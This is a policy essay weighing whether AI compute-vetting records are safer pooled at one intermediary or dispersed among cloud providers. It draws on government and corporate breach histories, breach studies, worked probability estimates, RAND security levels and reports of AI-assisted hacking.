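On 8 December 2024 BeyondTrust, a software supplier, told the US Treasury that hackers had obtained a key protecting its remote technical-support service. The key let them get past the service's security, reach Treasury employees' computers and open unclassified documents. The Department of the Treasury (2024) described this in a letter to two senators on 30 December and attributed the break-in to a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. A Treasury spokesperson told CyberScoop that the hackers had reached "several" computers, though later press reports put the number in the hundreds.

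The Treasury decides which foreign companies the United States sanctions, and Computer Weekly called its sanctions office a "very obvious target". CNN reported in January 2025, citing American officials, that the hackers had also breached the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks. That office has to work out who really owns the companies it examines, so its records resemble the ownership files and verdicts in a compute check about as closely as any government records do.

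The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks. In April 2025 it told Congress that hackers had read some of its officials' emails, including highly sensitive information about the condition of banks. According to Bloomberg, the hackers had been in the email system since mid-2023, watched about 100 officials and could read about 150,000 messages. They used an administrator's account. The government hasn't publicly said who they were, so the Treasury's accusation against China shouldn't be assumed to include this breach.

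Bloomberg also reported that two large banks, JPMorgan Chase and BNY, started sending the OCC less information electronically. If AI developers reacted the same way to a breach, a regulator would have trouble doing its checks even if the thieves had taken nothing important.

In both cases the thieves got what officials had on their own computers or in their inboxes, which security around a central database doesn't protect. An examiner who has a question about a customer will attach the file to an email. An intermediary that sends a regulator only its conclusions would reduce this risk, because a thief who got into the regulator's email would not find the documents behind them. That advantage would shrink with every appeal or investigation, because the regulator would then ask for the documents.

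We hear about a larger share of government breaches than of corporate ones, so the known cases do not show that governments are worse custodians. Federal agencies have to tell Congress about major incidents, as the Treasury did, while a private company can often keep quiet if the thieves took no personal data. The Treasury also had detailed logs, while many of the telephone companies that Salt Typhoon entered did not.

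Developers outside the United States might worry about the regulator itself. Heim and colleagues warn that states would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained through compute oversight. They cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist the country's intelligence work, and 2022 American surveillance orders that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. If the intermediary were in Washington, the US government could reach a Paris developer's records without hacking anything. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could instead report each customer to the allied government of the country where the customer is based. This would spread the records among countries, some of which would protect them better than others.

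### Outside auditors

Outside auditors may become another group of custodians within weeks. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so auditors could start work before anyone has settled what they need to see.

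An auditor that examines how a company controls its most powerful models will probably learn which models it is training and how it protects them. That information would be more sensitive than most of what a compute-vetting intermediary would hold. The six companies may well share auditors, because few firms understand the subject. If each company picked one of ten qualified firms at random, there would be about an 85 percent chance that at least two picked the same one. If only five firms qualified, at least two companies would have to share one.

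Accounting firms have long given each client its own team to keep rivals' secrets apart. This works fairly well against gossip but does little against a hacker who controls the firm's email. In 2017 The Guardian reported that hackers had got into the email system of Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, through an administrator's account protected only by a password. American accountants must also keep their papers for seven years after auditing a listed company. If AI auditors did the same, each would accumulate documents on several generations of models. They could avoid this by reading sensitive documents on the company's premises and taking away only their conclusions, but anyone who later doubted an audit would have to rely on the company to have kept the documents.

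### Designs that leave less to steal

The simplest precaution is for the intermediary to issue a certificate that lasts a year and then delete the papers. If it checks 40 developers a year and each check takes two weeks, it holds only one or two files on an average day.

An intruder who stayed for 76 days, as long as the Equifax theft lasted, would see about ten of the 40 files. One who stayed for eleven months, as long as one intruder spent inside OPM, would see about 38. Deletion is therefore a good defence against a quick theft, but a poor one against a long intrusion unless the intermediary also finds intruders quickly.

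Deletion also destroys the evidence behind the intermediary's decisions. An auditor can't tell whether the intermediary passed a front company through carelessness, and a rejected developer can't point to the document that the intermediary misread. The intermediary could instead return the file to the developer and keep only a fingerprint of it, computed with a formula such as SHA-256. This is much safer than fingerprinting Social Security numbers, because nobody can guess a whole file of scanned documents. In an appeal, the developer would produce the file, and the fingerprint would prove that it was unaltered. Audits would still be difficult, because a front company that passed vetting would have a reason to lose its copy. The rules could cancel the certificate of any developer that can't produce its file, but by then the front company may have finished its training run.

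Another design keeps identity files and usage records in separate organisations, linked by codes like those in the stock-trading database. A thief would have to breach both to match a small developer's identity to its usage, but a large developer may be identifiable from its usage alone. The separation also gives little protection if both organisations use the same email provider. An investigator who needs both sets of records has to make two requests and wait for two answers, and a developer that appeals may find each organisation blaming the other for the error.

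The third approach is to find customers that several clouds have in common without making a joint list. Egan and Heim suggest a technique called private set intersection. One version works like this for clouds A and B, with tiny numbers in place of the enormous ones a real system would use:

1. A and B use the same public formula to turn each customer's company number into a smaller number. A customer they share becomes 5 at both.
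2. A picks a secret number, 3. It multiplies three 5s together to get 125, divides by 23 (a number everyone knows) and sends B the remainder, 10.
3. B picks its own secret, 7. It multiplies seven 5s together, divides by 23 and sends A the remainder, 17.
4. Each then does the same to the number it received. B multiplies seven 10s together and A multiplies three 17s together. Both are left with a remainder of 14, so they know the customer is the same.

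If B's customer had been 6 instead of 5, the results would have been 14 and 4, and neither cloud would have learned the other's customer. The method works only if it is impractical to work back from a remainder without the secret. More elaborate methods can add up a shared customer's usage and reveal the name only if the total crosses a threshold, so a thief at the intermediary would find little except the names of customers over the threshold. NSTAC had doubts about KYC, but it saw "great promise" in technology that lets companies share information without giving up privacy.

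The method has a weakness that matters more for AI than for most uses. A spy who controls A's system could add the name of every known AI developer to A's list and see which ones match at B. With 40 names to try, this would take minutes. It would reveal which developers rent from which cloud, though not how much they rent. It would help to limit how often the clouds compare lists and to have an outsider check that every name on A's list belongs to a real customer.

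Cloud providers can also miss a match. A subsidiary has its own company number, so the results will differ unless both providers have traced it to the same parent. Tracing it requires the ownership papers, so the technique can replace a central list of customers but not the identity check. Egan and Heim add that American competition law may restrict what rival providers can share, though regulators have let companies share information about cyber threats.

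A system like this would be hard to audit. If B leaves a favoured customer off its list, there is no match and no record that anyone should have looked. Customers the system wrongly misses will not complain, though a developer it flags can appeal, because A and B can then open their files on that one customer.

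## One custodian or many: the cases compared and the risk calculated

Suppose ten cloud providers each hold a tenth of the records on AI developers, and each has a 5 percent chance of a breach every year. Together they would lose an average of 5 percent of the records a year. An intermediary that held all the records and had a 2 percent annual chance of a breach would lose an average of 2 percent, so on these made-up figures it is safer. It would not be safer if the providers kept copies of everything they sent it, and it might not be if the records were so much more valuable together that a foreign state made a special effort to steal them. Nobody knows the real percentages, and famous breaches are a poor guide to them because databases that are never breached rarely become famous.

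### The cases side by side

| Case | Attacker | How custodians held the records | Way in | Time to detection | Share lost | Known use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPM, 2014–15 | Probably China | Pooled, with some copies at contractors | A contractor's password | About 11 months | Files on 21.5 million people, probably nearly everyone checked since 2000 | The CIA reportedly withdrew officers as a precaution |
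| Equifax, 2017 | Members of China's army, prosecutors allege | Pooled, with similar files at two other bureaus | An unpatched website | 11 weeks | Identity details of 56 percent of American adults, but apparently not the main credit files | None |
| Telephone companies, found in 2024 | Hackers working for China | Partitioned by company | Mostly unknown; otherwise old router flaws | At least three years | Unknown; the hackers entered at least nine American companies | None confirmed |
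| Microsoft email, 2023 | Hackers linked to China | Separate mailboxes behind one login system | A stolen signing key | About a month | Mail at 22 organisations, though the key could open almost any customer's | None public |
| Snowflake, 2024 | Criminals | Partitioned by customer | Stolen passwords | About a month to recognise the campaign | Unknown; up to 165 organisations | Extortion and attempted sale |
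| Consolidated Audit Trail, since 2020 | None known | Trades pooled, names now left with brokers | – | – | None known | – |

The hackers relied heavily on passwords and keys in all five thefts. At Equifax and the telephone companies, they found more logins once they were inside. A custodian of any size can require a second login factor and install patches, so these failures are weak evidence about how many custodians there should be.

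The column on the share lost is the least reliable, because OPM and many of the phone companies kept too few logs. Outsiders noticed the Microsoft theft, and apparently most of the thefts from phone companies, before the custodians did.

The number of custodians affected how much one theft yielded. One intruder copied nearly all of OPM's background files, whereas the telephone hackers had to get into one company after another. But a fair test of dispersal would need custodians with little in common, and the telephone companies used the same kind of router, while the Snowflake victims used the same login system. A theft from a custodian that shared little with the others would probably be small and unlikely to prompt a year-long congressional investigation.

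### The cases that are missing

Imagine a country with 100 large pools of records and 1,000 small custodians. Each year thieves get into 2 percent of the pools and 5 percent of the small custodians. That makes two thefts from pools, which newspapers cover for months, and 50 from small custodians, most of which get a paragraph in the trade press. In this example, a small custodian is two and a half times as likely to be breached, but someone who judged by the headlines would conclude that pools are easier to rob.

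Real pools that have apparently escaped a theft on Equifax's scale, such as those of its two main competitors, are easy to overlook in the same way. The table includes the Consolidated Audit Trail only because its design resembles that of a compute-vetting intermediary.

The table also omits thefts that nobody discovered, which are more likely to be the work of states. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts, including six government specialists in information security, for its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Many of the national-security experts said that the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. If one state theft in five becomes public, the four attributed to China in the table imply 20 in all, and we can't say how many of the other 16 were from pools.

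Leaving out the pools that escaped theft makes pooling look too dangerous. The effect of leaving out undiscovered thefts is harder to guess. Small custodians often lack the logs or staff to notice a spy, which would make dispersal look safer than it is. But a spy would take the most care over the richest pool, which would make pooling look safer than it is.

### Statistical studies

Researchers can avoid the first of these problems by comparing organisations that suffered breaches with similar ones that didn't. This method still leaves out undiscovered thefts, and most of the breaches it includes have nothing to do with espionage.

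Three researchers at the University of Maryland followed 504 American universities over four years. Universities that made their computing decisions centrally had fewer breaches, according to Maryland Smith Research's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020). Each of the study's 1,278 observations covered one university in one year, and only one observation included two reported breaches. The researchers related breaches to each university's earlier circumstances, because a university that has just been hacked may spend heavily on security, which would make the spending look like a cause of the hack.

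Universities with many different systems and suppliers gained most from central control. The researchers attribute this to the central office's ability to hire a security specialist, which a single department can rarely afford. The office can also warn every department as soon as one finds a weakness. An earlier version of the work, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017), also found fewer breaches at universities that hired other firms to handle their security, after correcting for the fact that universities choose whether to do so.

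This is decent evidence for specialists and common standards, but much weaker evidence for a common database. The researchers measured who makes the decisions, and a university with one computing office may still keep its records on a hundred servers. A government could impose one strict set of security rules on ten cloud companies and get some of the benefit without pooling their records. The researchers also counted breaches rather than stolen records. Everyone in the argument over pooling can accept that one good custodian will have fewer breaches than ten ordinary ones, but they disagree about how bad a breach of that one custodian would be.

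Well-run universities may also be more likely both to centralise and to avoid breaches, in which case good management would explain part of the difference in breach rates. But a central office probably detects and reports more of its breaches, so the real difference could be larger than the researchers found.

Hospital mergers are closer to the creation of a pool, since two sets of patient records come under one owner and often end up in one system. Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, used breach reports to the US health department from 2010 to 2022. The study took hospitals that were within a year of signing a merger, before or after, and compared them with hospitals whose own mergers were at least two years away. The second group is a good comparison because it is also made up of the kind of hospital that merges.

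| Chance of | Hospitals merging later | Hospitals merging now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any breach in the two years around signing | 3% | 6% |
| A hacking breach in the year before signing | 0.14% | 1.41% |
| A hacking breach in the year after signing | 0.38% | 1.19% |

The tenfold increase before signing is the most surprising result, because the two hospitals could not yet have joined their computer systems. Clement's explanation is that news of the deal draws hackers' attention and gives them information about the hospitals. Incompatible systems add to the risk once the hospitals start connecting them. Breaches by insiders, such as staff misusing patients' files, did not rise significantly. The increase was smaller in deals involving a publicly traded hospital company, which Clement attributes to better organisation.

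The tenfold figure shouldn't carry too much weight. A 0.14 percent chance is about one hospital in 700, so a handful of cases could change it a lot. The government data also record when hospitals reported their breaches, which may be months after the hackers got in, so some breaches may be counted in the wrong year. Managers busy with a merger may simply neglect security. Clement got similar results with a window that ran to three years after the deal, but none of this shows whether a merged hospital is more or less safe ten years later.

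The evidence on size alone is contradictory. The American Hospital Association (2019), which represents hospitals and was defending mergers, argued that large hospital groups protect records better because they can afford more experts and technology. It cited a journalistic investigation of exposed X-rays and scans. But Security Magazine's *Risk of Data Breaches at Hospitals is Greater at Larger Facilities* (2017) describes a study led by a Johns Hopkins researcher that found a higher risk of a breach at larger hospitals and major teaching hospitals. More than 30 hospitals in the study had suffered at least two breaches since 2009.

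Both could be right, because the risk to a hospital differs from the risk to a patient. Suppose a large hospital has ten times as many patients as a small one and three times as many breaches. If every breach exposes all of a hospital's files, a patient of the large hospital is three times as likely to be a victim as a patient of the small one. If every breach is a lost laptop with 500 patients' records on it, the large hospital's patient is less than a third as likely to be a victim. The first case applies to a compute-vetting intermediary, because its whole collection might fit on a single laptop.

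### A worked example

None of these studies gives a figure for the risk to compute records, so the percentages below are illustrative. They help show which assumptions determine the answer.

Suppose ten providers hold equal parts of the records, and each has a 5 percent chance of a breach in a year, independently of the others. The chance that none is breached is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, which leaves a 40 percent chance of at least one breach. The expected share lost is 5 percent. The chance of losing everything, which would take a breach at all ten providers in the same year, is 0.05^10, or about one in 10 trillion.

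An intermediary with a 2 percent chance of a breach has an expected loss of 2 percent of the records, but it loses either all of them or none. A government that could tolerate losing a tenth of the records every two or three years, but not losing all of them, might reasonably prefer the providers even though their expected loss is higher.

The comparison changes over ten years. Each provider then has a 40 percent chance of at least one breach, and the intermediary has an 18 percent chance. A patient state would on average have stolen records from four of the ten providers. The ten-year risk matters most for permanent facts such as birthplaces, and much less for old usage records.

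So far the example assumes that either the providers or the intermediary hold the records, but not both. In practice providers have to keep billing records and may keep everything else as well. An intermediary that copies all the records is then an eleventh custodian. A record is safe only if neither its provider nor the intermediary is breached, so its exposure rises from 5 percent to 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or 6.9 percent. However well the intermediary guards its copy, the total cannot fall below the original 5 percent. RAND lists exploiting extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the standard ways of stealing AI models, and recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems.

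Moving identity files to the intermediary could reduce risk more than moving usage records, because identity files are replicated. If three clouds each hold a copy, the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.95^3, or 14 percent. That chance would fall to 2 percent if all three clouds deleted their copies and relied on the intermediary, but would rise to 16 percent if they kept their copies and the intermediary held another.

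Suppose a realistic intermediary takes over records that account for 60 percent of the collection's value to a spy, such as ownership papers and stated purposes, and the providers delete their copies. The other 40 percent stays with the providers. The expected loss is then 0.4 × 5 percent plus 0.6 × 2 percent, or 3.2 percent, well below the original 5 percent.

That figure leaves out linkage value, the additional information a spy gains by having the records together. If linkage value adds 30 percent of the original total, the intermediary holds 90 percent of that total instead of 60 percent, and the expected loss is 3.8 percent.

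| Arrangement | Chance of any theft in a year | Expected loss, as a share of the original value | Most that one theft could take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten providers hold everything | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| The intermediary holds everything | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| The intermediary holds copies of everything | 41% | 6.9% | 100% |
| 60 percent of the value moves | 41% | 3.2% | 60% |
| The same, with linkage value | 41% | 3.8% | 90% |

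In the last row, the move reduces the average loss only if the intermediary's risk is below about 3.3 percent. The providers still lose an average of 2 percent of the original value, so the intermediary's average loss must stay below the other 3 percent, and 3 divided by 0.9 is about 3.3.

A more general version of this limit does not require guessing the absolute risks. If a share m of the value moves and linkage adds L, the intermediary's risk has to be below the providers' risk multiplied by m/(m + L). When m is 60 percent and L is 30 percent, that multiplier is two-thirds. If a provider's risk were 15 percent a year, the intermediary would be the better choice as long as its own risk was below 10 percent. If L were 60 percent instead, the intermediary's risk would have to be less than half of a provider's.

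Five percent may well be too low for the large clouds. Microsoft alone had three serious intrusions in about three years, so an intermediary may not find it very hard to do better.

The intermediary could still be too risky in its early years. Governments would announce it long before it opened, and it would then connect to one provider after another, much as merging hospitals do. If its risk doubled during this period, as the hospitals' did, it would rise from 2 to 4 percent, above the 3.3 percent limit. It could reduce the danger by starting with a few providers and adding the most sensitive records last.

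### Shared flaws

The example also assumes that the providers' breaches are independent, which the router and Snowflake thefts give good reason to doubt. Suppose that 1 percentage point of each provider's 5 percent comes from a flaw that all ten share, perhaps in a login product. The expected share lost remains 5 percent, because no provider's risk has changed. The chance of at least one theft in a year falls from 40 to 34 percent, because some of the breaches happen together. But the chance of losing everything rises from one in 10 trillion to one in 100, half the intermediary's chance.

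A thief who robbed all ten would also gain the linkage value. That brings the expected loss under dispersal to 5.3 percent and raises the intermediary's limit from 3.3 to about 3.7 percent, provided the records left with the providers no longer reveal the links. Shared flaws therefore make dispersal look worse, though in this example they don't change the average much. They matter more to someone who chose dispersal to avoid a total loss.

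States have good reason to look for such flaws. RAND's researchers point out that a flaw in widely used software takes substantial resources to find and few to reuse on other targets. But each use risks revealing the flaw, so a state might save its best ones for something more valuable than customer records.

An intermediary can share the providers' flaws. If it buys the same login product, it takes on the same 1 percent risk. If it rents servers from a provider, a thief who controls that provider's systems may be able to reach the intermediary's records too. The intermediary gets the full benefit of being separate only if it runs on different equipment, which would cost more.

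### A thief who tries harder

The intermediary's 2 percent risk depends on how many campaigns are directed at it. Suppose a state mounts one serious campaign a year, with a 2 percent chance of success. With two campaigns, the risk rises to 1 − 0.98^2, or almost 4 percent, and the intermediary is no longer the better choice. If a state that used to run one campaign against each of the ten providers directed all ten at the intermediary instead, the risk would be 18 percent. The expected loss would be about 16 percent, even if the providers were no longer attacked.

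That extreme figure is too pessimistic. Defences that defeat the first campaign will probably defeat a second that uses the same methods, so ten campaigns are not ten independent chances of success. Some spies also want only one developer's records and will attack whoever holds them. But the basic worry is sound, and Clement's hospitals offer some support for it, since hacking rose as soon as a merger could have become public knowledge. Most of those hackers probably wanted money, though, and a state that follows the AI industry could find its targets without a public announcement.

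### Whether 2 percent is attainable against a state

RAND's report is about protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Weights are a much more valuable target than customer records. The report defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same scale.

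| Level | Attacker it should stop | Largest operation of this kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

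Stealing compute customers' records would probably be an ordinary operation. According to RAND, the most capable states can mount more than 100 ordinary operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. They would more likely direct a top-priority operation at the models themselves, so an intermediary should aim for at least level 4.

Even level 4 doesn't guarantee a risk as low as 2 percent. RAND defines it as likely to thwart "most" such operations. If the intermediary faced one every year and stopped 80 percent of them, its annual risk would be 20 percent. To get down to 2 percent, it would have to face only one every ten years, or still face one a year but stop 98 percent. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

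An absolute risk of 2 percent a year therefore looks optimistic if a capable state really wants the records. But the intermediary only has to be sufficiently safer than the providers, and most of the same operations would probably also breach a provider at level 2 or 3. An intermediary that reached level 4 could be safe enough even with a risk well above 2 percent, but one that operated like an ordinary office, with its files in email and shared folders, probably could not.

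RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. People in the industry have since begun planning for level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of requirements for AI companies that want to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The requirements include a network with no outside connections, buildings designed like those for secret government work, and a rule that nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone.

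Much of this would be easier for an intermediary than for an AI company. An AI company has to give researchers and customers access to its models and secure thousands of specialised chips. A small intermediary would need only a few offline computers, which it could keep in one locked room. Providers could send their usage figures on encrypted drives once a month. Monthly deliveries would be too slow for a bank but probably fast enough to catch a three-month training run.

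Other protections transfer poorly to customer records. Model weights take up terabytes, so one of RAND's main defences is to limit how fast data can leave the building. That does little to protect a collection of records the size of an email attachment. In their small size, the records resemble the research ideas that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person and system gets only the information needed for the job. This works quite well for identity checks, because an employee can verify passports without seeing anybody's chip-hours. The search for split training runs is harder to compartmentalise, because a person or program has to see all the totals together.

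The experts Thiergart and colleagues consulted worried most about people, including staff who take bribes or talk too freely. The researchers leave open whether private companies can vet employees well enough for level 5 without government help. The obvious help is a security clearance, but that would put the employees' background forms into the government database that succeeded OPM's, and a spy could start there.

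### What AI-assisted hacking changes

Much of the evidence above comes from before AI models became good at hacking. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports that specialists had reviewed the network's security design and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

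Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. For all of these reasons, a real company would be harder to break into. Even so, an intermediary can no longer assume that a carefully designed network is enough protection by itself. It also needs people or software that can spot an intruder within hours. T-Mobile's staff did well to catch theirs within days, but by then a similar intruder could have copied an intermediary's whole collection.

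Hackers already use such tools in real attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers mostly use cheap models with software written for testing defences. The FBI says that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these tools, Artex. The centre found that the tools exploit familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys, and are easy to detect, though later versions may be harder to detect.

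If AI doubles everybody's risk, the choice between one custodian and many stays the same. The providers' risk rises from 5 to 10 percent and the intermediary's from 2 to 4, but the intermediary still has the lower expected loss, at 7.6 percent against 10. AI affects the choice only if it helps thieves more against one arrangement than the other.

AI hacking agents probably weaken dispersal more than pooling. Stealing records from ten companies used to require ten times the access and much more labour, and even a state has a limited number of skilled hackers. An AI agent can work on all ten networks at once for little more than the cost of the computing. Cheaper labour makes less difference to the security of a single pool, because a state that wanted the records badly enough could already assign its best people to it. Flaws shared by several providers also become more dangerous, because agents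 can try a new one at every provider before the slowest has installed the patch.

Defenders benefit from AI as well. Richard Horne, who heads the British centre, says companies are finding and fixing flaws faster than ever, with more than a thousand patched in one month in Linux, the operating system on most servers (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The patches help only once they are installed. An intermediary with five computers could install them in an afternoon, while a cloud company has to update a vast number of machines without interrupting its customers. But the cloud company has far more security engineers and probably better tools for watching its network.

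For now the balance seems to favour attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the centre, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Nobody had then seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of patches. The centre reported a marked rise two months later, and after the British test it was telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

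Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, expects AI to make weaker attackers more dangerous, and in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level. For an intermediary, the most useful part of that level is keeping the computer off any network. An AI agent on the internet can't log in to a computer that isn't connected to it. A spy would have to tamper with one of the monthly drives or recruit one of the few people with a key to the room. Cloud providers can't protect their billing and usage records this way, because they need them online every day to run the service.
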